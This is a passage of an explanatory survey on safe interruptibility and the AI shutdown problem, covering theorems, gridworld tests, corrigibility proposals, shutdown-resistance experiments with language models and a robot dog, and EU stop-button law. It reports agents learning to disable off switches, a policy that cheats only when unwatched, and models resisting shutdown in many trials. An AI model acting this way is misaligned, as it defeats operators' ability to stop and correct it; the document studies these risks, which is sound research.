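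"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised learner. No computer could run this learner, but it can learn to act well in any deterministic world that a program could describe. Some writers had argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would resist being shut down because shutdown would reduce its reward. The idealised learner is a counterexample, though its designers built it to ignore interruptions when learning how to act.

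### Testing learners with an off switch

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two learners that use neural networks instead of tables. The agent had to reach a goal worth 50 points through a narrow corridor, losing a point for every step. One square in the corridor had a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent could disable this interruption by taking a longer path and stepping on a button first.

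Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, while A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press it. But Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code, which made the program record "up" when the interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up". If the program had recorded "left", the agent would have learned from the data that moving left in that square sometimes fails to move it, and the interruption would again have looked like part of the world. So the theorem doesn't apply to a Q-learning robot if somebody carries it indoors and the program records the trip as an attempt to fetch a box.

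Whether a learning method takes account of interruptions depends on which quantity it maximises, not on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that a repaired Sarsa is still on-policy but ignores interruptions as Q-learning does. *Evolution strategies*, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, take full account of interruptions. On the off-switch test, evolution strategies and ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch, while Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa generally did not.

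In another of their tests, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation before the real task, and aborted the task if the policy cheated in the simulation. Q-learning produced a policy that cheated in both, so the supervisor always stopped it. Evolution strategies produced a policy that cheated only in the real task. That policy earned more reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's is preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious.

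Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. A Q-learning agent drank it because it valued the drunken state as if it could still walk straight to the goal. A robot trained to ignore its operator's overrides might similarly ignore the damage that a shortcut over rubble does to its steering. Engineers can avoid this by recording the action the robot carried out when an operator overrides it, but the action its policy chose when its steering is damaged, so that the poor result counts against being damaged.

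### The conditions of the proof on a real machine

For Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, the proofs require the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. An arm with ten joints that can each take ten positions has ten billion postures. At 20 postures a second, it would need about 16 years to try each one once. Real robots use neural networks that generalise from far fewer examples, and the proofs don't cover these. Rainbow's result is some evidence that interruptions can leave the goal unchanged in a neural network too, but it comes from a very small grid.

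The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage. A drone wrecked by hitting a crane, for example, can't go back and try the other side. Operators often interrupt to prevent such accidents, so the condition is least likely to hold where interruption matters most. Training in a simulator comes much closer to meeting this condition because a crashed drone can start again, but no one there is in real danger.

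The proofs also need some interruptions to fail. If the operator stopped the robot every time it approached a certain door, the robot would never learn what was behind it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta_t$ rise to 1 only slowly. One schedule that they show to be slow enough is

$$\theta_t=1-\frac{c}{\ln t},$$

where $c$ is between 0 and 1. With $c=1$, about 7 per cent of stops would still fail after a million steps and about 5 per cent after a billion. A smaller $c$ would reduce these figures, but the robot would explore more slowly. Nobody should accept an emergency stop that fails on purpose, even occasionally.

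In practice the problem is smaller than the formula suggests, because the schedule has to work even for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If the operator presses the button only some of the times the robot is near the door, the robot can explore the other times, and every press can still stop it. Engineers can also keep the hardware stop fully effective and give up the guarantee about what the robot learns. That guarantee covers only the long run and puts no limit on how long a robot might avoid the yard before it learns not to.

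Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct. Suppose the delivery company pauses its drone whenever residents complain about the noise, hoping it will learn to avoid their roofs. If the drone is safely interruptible, it will keep preferring routes over the roofs despite the pauses, because its reward is for fast delivery. The company has to change the reward function and retrain the drone.

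### What a safely interruptible robot might still do

A safely interruptible robot has no reason to disable its stop button, but it also has no reason to protect it. In the off-switch test, the button that disabled the interruption was away from the agent's shortest path to the goal. If that button had been on the path, a safely interruptible agent would have stepped on it. Similarly, a household robot that needed a free socket might unplug the receiver for its own stop signal.

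The robot also won't prepare for a stop, because it acts as though none is coming. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its operator interrupts for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The operator would want the robot to put down whatever it was carrying before each interruption. They leave this as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, described safe interruptibility as one piece of corrigibility. It makes an agent indifferent to changes in its policy, such as an operator taking over for a while, but not necessarily to changes in its final goal. An agent could have either kind of indifference without the other, so a machine that reasons about its own future might tolerate a pause and still try to prevent retraining.

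*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly, to mean that people can halt an AI agent or change its course whenever they need to and undo what it has done, and that the agent cannot interfere with these controls. The theorem doesn't prevent tampering or make actions reversible. For stopping an agent, the document recommends mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with privileges that the agent lacks. A robot could have such a mechanism and still learn to stay out of the yard, so an operator may need both the mechanism and training that keeps interruptions from changing the robot's goal.

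### When one robot learns from another's interruptions

A robot can also learn from interruptions of other robots. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them when he wants to slow down for snow.

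Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this. With several learners, the best policy for each one depends on what the others do, so there may be no fixed optimum for the original definition to refer to. El Mhamdi and colleagues define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by the individual updates instead. The learners must still be able to explore everything, and each update must satisfy

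$$P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t,\theta)=P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t).$$

Given all the learners' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of interruption does not affect what a learner learns from that step.

Q-learning meets this condition if every learner can see what all the others did. If each learner sees only its own action, Q-learning can fail even in a simple game. Suppose two robots each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. The second robot currently prefers 1, chooses at random 10 per cent of the time, and has to play 1 when interrupted. Without interruptions, the first robot earns a reward 5 per cent of the times it chooses 0. If interruptions force 90 per cent of the second robot's moves, this drops to 0.5 per cent. The first robot cannot tell that the second robot's operator caused the drop.

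El Mhamdi and colleagues tell every learner when any of them has been interrupted, and discard those steps from training. They prove that this works if the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the action but not on what happens next. Real operators may not meet this condition. For example, if an operator takes over whenever a robot's wheels begin to slip, and the program labels those steps as interrupted, discarding them will remove the evidence that the floor is slippery.

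### Moving the interrupted robot into a simulation

Another proposal hides the interruption from the learner. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) designed a stop button that disconnects the learner from the robot's body and connects it to a simulation of the same place. The learner continues the task there and earns simulated reward while the operator drives the real robot to safety.

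Returning control is harder, because the robot may now be far from its work and would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore copy the learner. The copy steers the real robot back to work without learning, while the original continues in the simulation. When the robot reaches a place with the highest reward it has ever received, the program deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

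The test used a small grid where the agent earned 10 points for each step on one square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button that sent the agent away from that square, and the agent could disable the button.

| When the person used the button | Score | Did the agent disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | no |
| Only after training | 5,655 | no |
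| During training | 9,945 | yes |
| During training, with the simulation | 9,967 | no |
| During training, with the simulation but an immediate return | 9,758 | no |

The perfect score with the simulation includes reward for work the real agent did not do, since it spent 263 steps away from its square or on the way back. The version with immediate return is also less safe than it appears in the table. It disabled the button every time when Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being away from the square. The full version still did not disable it.

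It may seem surprising that Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to disable the button, since it used Q-learning. This probably happened because remote control moved the agent without the program recording those movements as the agent's own actions. Recording them correctly would probably be easier than building a second, simulated world. On a real robot, the simulation would have to match the cameras, the physics and any people in the room when the robot was stopped. Riedl and Harrison tested only grids, offer no proof, and assume that the robot cannot inspect or alter the switch between the real and simulated worlds.

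### Robots that are supposed to learn from takeovers

Many robots now learn by imitation, at least at first. One such method, behaviour cloning, has no reward function, so an interruption loses the policy no reward and training does not teach it to avoid interruptions. But engineers often want a robot to learn from what a person does after taking over. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a system for training real robots without a reward function. Every 0.2 seconds, the system checks whether the person has taken control. If so, it sends the person's action to the robot and saves that action for training.

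Some reinforcement learning methods penalise the robot for needing a person to take over. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins, so that the robot can learn from the takeover even if the person's actions are far from ideal. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over the steps just before a takeover, with the largest share on the last step. It penalises only the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for the task.

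These methods deliberately do the opposite of what safe interruptibility requires. This is reasonable when a takeover means that the robot has made a mistake, but takeovers are an imperfect sign of mistakes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. A robot that is penalised for takeovers may also avoid the penalty by making it harder to take over, as Bob's car did, rather than by doing the task better. A car in traffic has many more ways to make takeovers harder than a robot arm in a laboratory does.

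An operator therefore has to tell the training program why an interruption happened. The dispatcher who pauses the drone for a rescue helicopter wants it to learn nothing from the pause, while a pilot who takes over because the drone is too close to a balcony wants it to learn a lot. If the company retrains its drones on old flight logs that don't include the reasons for pauses, and scores each flight by delivery time, the drones may learn to avoid the streets around the hospital, for the same reason the warehouse robot stayed indoors.

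### Policy gradients and memory

Policy-gradient methods such as A2C make an action more likely when it is followed by more reward than expected. Interruptions can reduce that reward, so these methods can teach the robot to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe to interrupt.

A recent drone study uses a partial remedy. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained simulated drones with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and adopted the 2016 interruption scheme. When a supervisor overrides the drone, the policy still proposes an action but the drone doesn't carry it out. Training therefore sets the *advantage* of that step, which measures how much better than expected things went, to zero:

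$$\tilde A_t=\begin{cases}\hat A_t & \text{if the policy was in control}\\ 0 & \text{if the supervisor was in control.}\end{cases}$$

This prevents the policy from getting credit or blame for actions it didn't take, but it probably doesn't make the drone safely interruptible. The steps before the override keep their advantages, which still reflect the reward the drone lost during the override. A policy could therefore learn to avoid the places where overrides happen, much as Sarsa does.

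Conrad and colleagues mainly studied what happens after the supervisor hands control back. Their drones had to cross a 20-metre square among ten moving obstacles with patchy sensor data, so the policy needed a memory of earlier readings. During an override, this memory continues to update while the drone makes manoeuvres that the policy didn't choose. To isolate the memory's effect, the researchers put the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted one, leaving the drone's position unchanged, and collisions increased by 4.6 per cent. Long overrides did more harm than several short ones. With a single override of 20 steps, 48 per cent of all flights failed although a matching flight without the override succeeded. With four overrides of five steps each, the figure was about 30 per cent.

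Clearing the memory after an override made collisions more frequent, because it also erased useful information. The policy did better with an extra input that showed when its last action had been replaced and what action it had proposed. In the main comparison, collisions caused by interruption fell from 15 per cent of flights to 4–6 per cent. When a human operator took over, ruined flights fell from about 65 per cent to 21–25 per cent, though this test involved only one person and 40 flights for each design.

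A drone can come out of an override still heading for the right address but with a misleading memory of the traffic around it. Safe interruptibility doesn't address this problem, which arises even when the parameters are fixed and the goal stays the same.

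## When a robot has a reason to prevent its own shutdown

Some of the agents in the off-switch test learned by trial and error that disabling the switch earned them more reward. A robot that plans ahead could reach the same conclusion before anyone had interrupted it. If it can predict that a person may switch it off before it finishes its job, it has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The *shutdown problem* is how to build a capable machine that shuts down when asked and doesn't try to influence whether anyone asks.

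### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the argument in one line: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The robot chooses actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goal.
2. It would achieve more of that goal if it stayed on than if somebody switched it off.
3. It can predict that somebody may switch it off.
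4. It has some way of making this less likely that costs less than it gains.
5. Nothing else in its goal counts against doing so.

If all five are true, the robot will try to prevent its own shutdown. Take a robot that patrols a building at night. A complete patrol is worth 1 and an incomplete one is worth 0, and the robot expects a guard to press its shutdown button with probability 0.3 before it finishes. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.7. If it makes the press impossible, at a cost of $c$ in time and battery, its expected score is $1-c$. Preventing the press is better when

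$$1-c>0.7,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad c<0.3.$$

The robot can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without fearing anything or valuing its own existence. It would also give up as much as 0.3 of the value of a patrol to clear a jammed door that spoiled three patrols in ten.

Many robots don't meet the third premise. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that presumably doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. The vision-language-action policies that reached for the wrong bowl are probably in the same position. But a planner built on a language model has learned about off switches from text and may see one through the robot's camera.

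The second premise isn't true of every goal, since a robot whose only aim was to save electricity would do well to switch itself off. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that such goals are rare. Their reasoning, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it, is that an agent that shuts down can never reach any other state, so shutting down removes options that most goals could use. For example, suppose a robot could end up in any of ten lasting situations, one of which is being switched off. If its goal ranked the ten at random, being switched off would come top only one time in ten.

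Engineers don't pick goals at random, but Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that training may still leave open which goal an agent learns. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could construct others that favour staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training also shapes behaviour in situations it didn't include. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, although both choices may fit its training data equally well. This is a good objection to the assumption that all the functions are equally likely, but training can still generalise in ways its designers didn't intend, as it did with the CoinRun agent.

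Thorstad also questions the fifth premise. A robot may have several goals, and one could be to respect people's wishes. If the patrol robot's own goal counted disobeying the guard as a loss of 0.5, preventing the button press would never be worthwhile. Under the argument, the robot therefore has a reason to stay on, but other reasons may outweigh it.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that people couldn't shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. That claim needs stronger premises than an operator's worry about injuries, because a catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have. A robot that resists shutdown while its wheel is on somebody's foot is already dangerous, and injuring that person wouldn't defeat most goals.

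### Rewarding the robot for shutting down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a goal that would remove the reason to resist. Their definition of corrigibility is broad. A corrigible machine tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they are broken, and preserves people's ability to correct it. For the shutdown button alone, they list five requirements:

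1. The goal gives the machine a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives no reason to cause the press.
4. It gives a reason to build other machines only if those machines also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the machine pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement rules out the obvious solution, a large reward for shutting down. If the patrol robot receives $u$ for shutting down after a press, leaving the button alone is worth $0.7+0.3u$. The robot gains by preventing the press when $c<0.3(1-u)$, and by ensuring a press when $c<0.7(u-1)$. With $u=0.5$, it would still give up as much as 0.15 to keep the guard from the button. With $u=2$, it would give up as much as 0.7 to get the guard to press it, and the easiest way might be to do something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the first problem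 arises when the reward is too low and the second when it is too high.

Only $u=1$ removes both incentives here. But the value of carrying on changes during the night, for instance when the robot finds an open window, so a fixed reward won't keep shutting down and carrying on equally valuable. Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which adjusts the reward to keep them equal. Like a safely interruptible robot, a robot with this adjustment has no reason to interfere with the button or to repair it.

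Engineers could instead penalize each kind of interference with shutdown. Soares and colleagues think the robot would still have a reason to interfere, because it would gain from finding a method that the penalties don't cover.

### Thornley's First Theorem

Perhaps the trouble comes from giving the robot numerical scores. Thornley shows that it arises even without them. In his setting, a machine can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability $g$. Trying to prevent a press lowers this to $f$, and trying to cause one raises it to $h$. He makes six assumptions about its preferences, which are a way of describing how it chooses:

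1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what else happens.
4. It is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
5. If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
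6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

The First Theorem concludes that a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. To see why, let $U$ be what the machine expects if the button stays unpressed and $P$ what it expects after a press. By the third and fourth assumptions, it ranks these prospects the same whatever it did to the button. It is therefore choosing between

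$$fP+(1-f)U,\qquad gP+(1-g)U,\qquad hP+(1-h)U.$$

Since $f<g<h$, the first mixture has the largest share of $U$. If the machine prefers $U$ to $P$ even slightly, then by the sixth assumption it prefers the first mixture.

A machine could avoid this by having no preference between $U$ and $P$, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful machine would rarely lack such a preference. He imagines a machine that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of equal length. If it can rank any two outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long life to 3 in a short one.

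The First Theorem covers machines that lose nothing later by interfering with the shutdown button, while the Third Theorem covers machines that have to give something up to do so. If a machine is patient enough to forgo 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, it may also forgo 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient machines are more useful, but they will also give up more to keep running.

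Engineers might try to break the third assumption by training the machine to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts they could be confident in the result. The machine might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, and its dislike might be too weak when it has unusually much to gain from interfering.

Thorstad thinks the third assumption may fail even without special training. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when he asks. A shutdown request could affect a machine in the same way. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so the machine may expect less from staying on. If the machine cares about people's wishes, interfering with the shutdown button after a request is also worse than interfering without one.

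This makes the theorem less alarming for a robot that cares what its operator wants. The theorem can't establish whether a particular robot does, because that depends on the results of its training. It also doesn't establish whether such a robot would interfere before anyone had made a request.

### Nayebi's result for a single reward

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment with the following three features. The robot earns no reward after it switches off. Tampering replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. Some catastrophic situations still earn a positive reward, because the designers' score leaves out what makes them catastrophic.

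With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that earns a reward of 0.1 a step while doing serious damage expects a discounted total of 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it switches off. If the best ordinary reward is 1 a step, no ordinary future is worth more than 10. Tampering that gives the robot a constant reward of 2.1 from the next step onwards is worth 18.9, so the robot does better by tampering than by doing anything its designers intended.

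The result depends heavily on its assumptions, which give the robot some reward for causing harm and none for being shut down. But a designer who has overlooked a kind of harm may well have assigned rewards this way by accident. The result covers rewards that the robot adds up over time with a discount factor above 0, so it doesn't rule out Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which sets the discount factor to 0.

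### Deferring to a person who may know better

All these machines treat their goal as settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

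Imagine that the patrol robot is considering whether to lock a fire door. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this is worth 10 to the guard and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth $6-4=2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the guard always knows whether the door should be locked, the robot gets the 10 when locking is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, so waiting is worth 6. If the guard makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

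$$0.6\times10\,(1-e)-0.4\times10\,e=6-10e.$$

At an error rate of 40 per cent, this is 2, and waiting has no advantage over acting at once. As the table shows, waiting loses its advantage at a lower error rate when the robot is more confident.

| | Robot 60% sure | Robot 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 8 |
| Wait, guard never wrong | 6 | 9 |
| Wait, guard wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 8 |
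| Wait, guard wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 7 |
| Wait, guard wrong 40% of the time | 2 | 5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide whether to switch it off, and that it gains by waiting if it thinks its action could turn out well or badly. But if the robot is certain of what the person wants, any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass them. If wrongly acting and wrongly stopping would be equally bad, the robot does better to wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Bypassing the person can be right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

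Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance uncertainty against usefulness.

The robot must also be unsure whether its goal is right, not just how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who wanted to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It doesn't doubt that satisfaction is the right aim, so their objections give it no reason to stop. The game also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might have a reason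 to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley suggests another solution, dropping the assumption that a machine can rank any two outcomes. He proposes that it have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time before shutdown. The patrol robot would rather check six rooms than five in a one-hour run, but it would have no preference between checking five rooms in a one-hour run and nine in a two-hour run.

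Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If the robot were indifferent between those two outcomes, it would prefer ten rooms in two hours to five rooms in one hour, and would again have a reason to delay its shutdown. Under Thornley's proposal it still has no preference, because the two options still differ in how long the robot runs.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested the idea in 2026 with agents that collect coins in a small grid. The agents could step on a button to make the episode last longer. As Thorstad explains, the researchers wanted the agents to choose among the possible lengths at random, and measured this by

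$$-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l),$$

where $\Pr(l)$ is the probability of a life of length $l$. With two possible lengths, the measure reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each half the time. A second measure compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. The trained agents did almost as well as possible on both.

Thorstad objects that the second measure can reduce how much the agent collects. If the short life offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that chooses at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent extends its life and collects 100. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long life, but when there are only two lengths it stays below half of what the ordinary agent collects. It also arises only where the agent can influence how long it runs, so the patrol robot avoids it if the guard alone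 controls the button.

The drawback may be harder to avoid in ordinary maintenance. Driving to a charger prolongs a robot's working life, so a robot with no preference about how long it operates might not do it. Engineers would have to train the robot to distinguish a flat battery from a shutdown.

### Putting obedience above the task

Nayebi avoids the limits of a single reward by giving the robot five. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The total score is a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for acting without permission.

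For example, the weights could be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. The robot scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting immediately, a difference of 20 after weighting. Truthfulness also runs from −1 to 1, so it can contribute a difference of at most 12. Avoiding irreversible effects can contribute 5, and a task score between −1 and 1 can contribute 2. Even if all three favoured acting immediately, they would add up to 19, and the robot would still wait.

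Nayebi proves that a robot maximising this total meets the requirements in a single round of the off-switch game, even if the person makes mistakes. Another theorem covers many rounds and robots that build other robots. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the robot has learned the five scores imperfectly, but a physical robot would still need to learn them accurately enough.

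The design also depends on the person's judgment. Nayebi shows that a corrigible robot can do more harm than good, for instance if a guard approves something damaging. A robot that always waits for a decision may also be too slow for some work. A person could approve a whole patrol in advance, but the robot would then be acting on permission given before it saw what was in the corridor.

The proposals can be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a robot should be uncertain about the person's wishes, leave some outcomes unranked in its preferences, and rank its values so that no amount of a lower one outweighs a higher one.

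### A robot dog and its shutdown button

Researchers have tested for shutdown resistance mostly in language models, and usually without a robot. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog through movement commands and saw through its camera. Its task was to patrol a room that contained a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". The model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

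With ten trials, the physical robot's true rate of resistance to shutdown could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so it may have behaved no differently from the simulated robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common, but the simulated robot still sometimes resisted.

The dog trials followed a larger set of text-only tests. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next one would shut it down. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it.

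When the user instructed the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent of trials for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction had priority over every other one. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model, than when it came from the user.

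Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro that used a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 84 per cent of the time when the user had told it in advance to allow shutdown, and 7 per cent of the time otherwise. When the instructions also gave shutdown priority over the task and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It still complied every time when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked in all 500 trials with o3 and with o4-mini. In a small replication for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with the original instructions and in none of 100 with the clearer ones.

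### What newer models do

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator. On three collections of tasks, they failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of tests. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one collection, but its rate on another was 0.9 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

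Most of the models complied less often when they could not check who had sent the shutdown request. On the collection with the highest rates, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23.0 per cent. Some of these refusals may have been sensible. When the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none.

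A robot in a public place could have trouble telling its operator's shutdown commands from a stranger's. If its planner obeys any sign that reads "shut down now", a stranger can halt it, but if the planner discounts such messages, it may ignore the operator too. A digital signature helps the planner identify the operator's commands, and a physical stop button avoids relying on the planner at all.

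These tests measured whether a model complied with a request it had already received. A model that persuaded its operator never to make one would have got a perfect score. The tests also covered only goals given in the models' instructions, so they provide little evidence about goals acquired in training.

### Misunderstanding, persistence and the drive to survive

A model may resist shutdown because it has misunderstood its instructions, because it is trying to finish its task, or because it values staying on for its own sake. The results with clearer instructions in Google DeepMind's tests are good evidence for misunderstanding. Gemini's written reasoning also sometimes suggested that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 received a shutdown request about its computing budget and decided to work faster before the budget ran out.

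But misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. Grok 4 kept resisting even after its instructions explicitly addressed the conflict, and Google DeepMind didn't test that model. Some newer models verified that a request was genuine and still carried on, which accounted for 60.8 per cent of the failures to comply in recorded sessions with real developers. Models often gave the unfinished task as their reason, though a stated reason may not be the real cause.

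Persistence with the task also fits Google DeepMind's best control experiment. When the shutdown request came after the maths problems were finished, all three models complied every time. The argument about the patrol robot predicts this, because once the patrol is complete, the robot gains nothing more by staying on and has no reason to make even a small effort to prevent a shutdown. The experiment therefore counts against a drive to survive, but not against the reasoning in Russell's remark about coffee. Clearer instructions may have worked both because they removed a confusion and because they gave the models a stronger reason to stop.

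An animal's drive to survive doesn't depend on a task in this way. Talwar's rats refused to jump from a dangerous height even under continuous reward, and a cockroach runs from a puff of air without calculating what its death would prevent. Unlike an animal, a robot can also be restarted, and an operator's promise to do so can weaken its reason to stay on. If a patrol that resumes after a pause is worth 0.9 instead of 0, the robot loses only 0.1 from a press, and preventing it is worth at most $0.3\times0.1=0.03$. But the promise won't help if the operator wants to shut the robot down to replace its goal, since the restarted robot would no longer pursue the old one.

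Training could still produce something closer to the animal's drive. A robot that earns reward only while it is switched on might come to value staying on for its own sake, much as the CoinRun agent came to run right. None of these experiments shows that this has happened. An operator can test for it by asking the robot to shut down when it has no work left and expects none, because a robot whose only goal was the patrol would then have no reason to resist.

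## What laws and standards on interruption require

Engineers can't yet prove that a robot will never resist being switched off, so lawmakers have concentrated on its makers and owners. Makers must provide a way to stop the machine, and owners must sometimes put someone in charge of stopping it. The European Union, the United States and China each have such rules, but they mostly cover different machines.

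### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to enable the people who oversee a "high-risk" system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then come to a halt "in a safe state". The halt need not be instant, so this wording would allow a humanoid to kneel before it switches off. The article covers only high-risk systems, such as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, or AI that employers use to choose staff.

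Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that under the Act, the provider builds the stop button and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, assigns someone to oversee it. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use. No public authority may press the button. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The Act doesn't define a safe state or set conditions for restarting the system.

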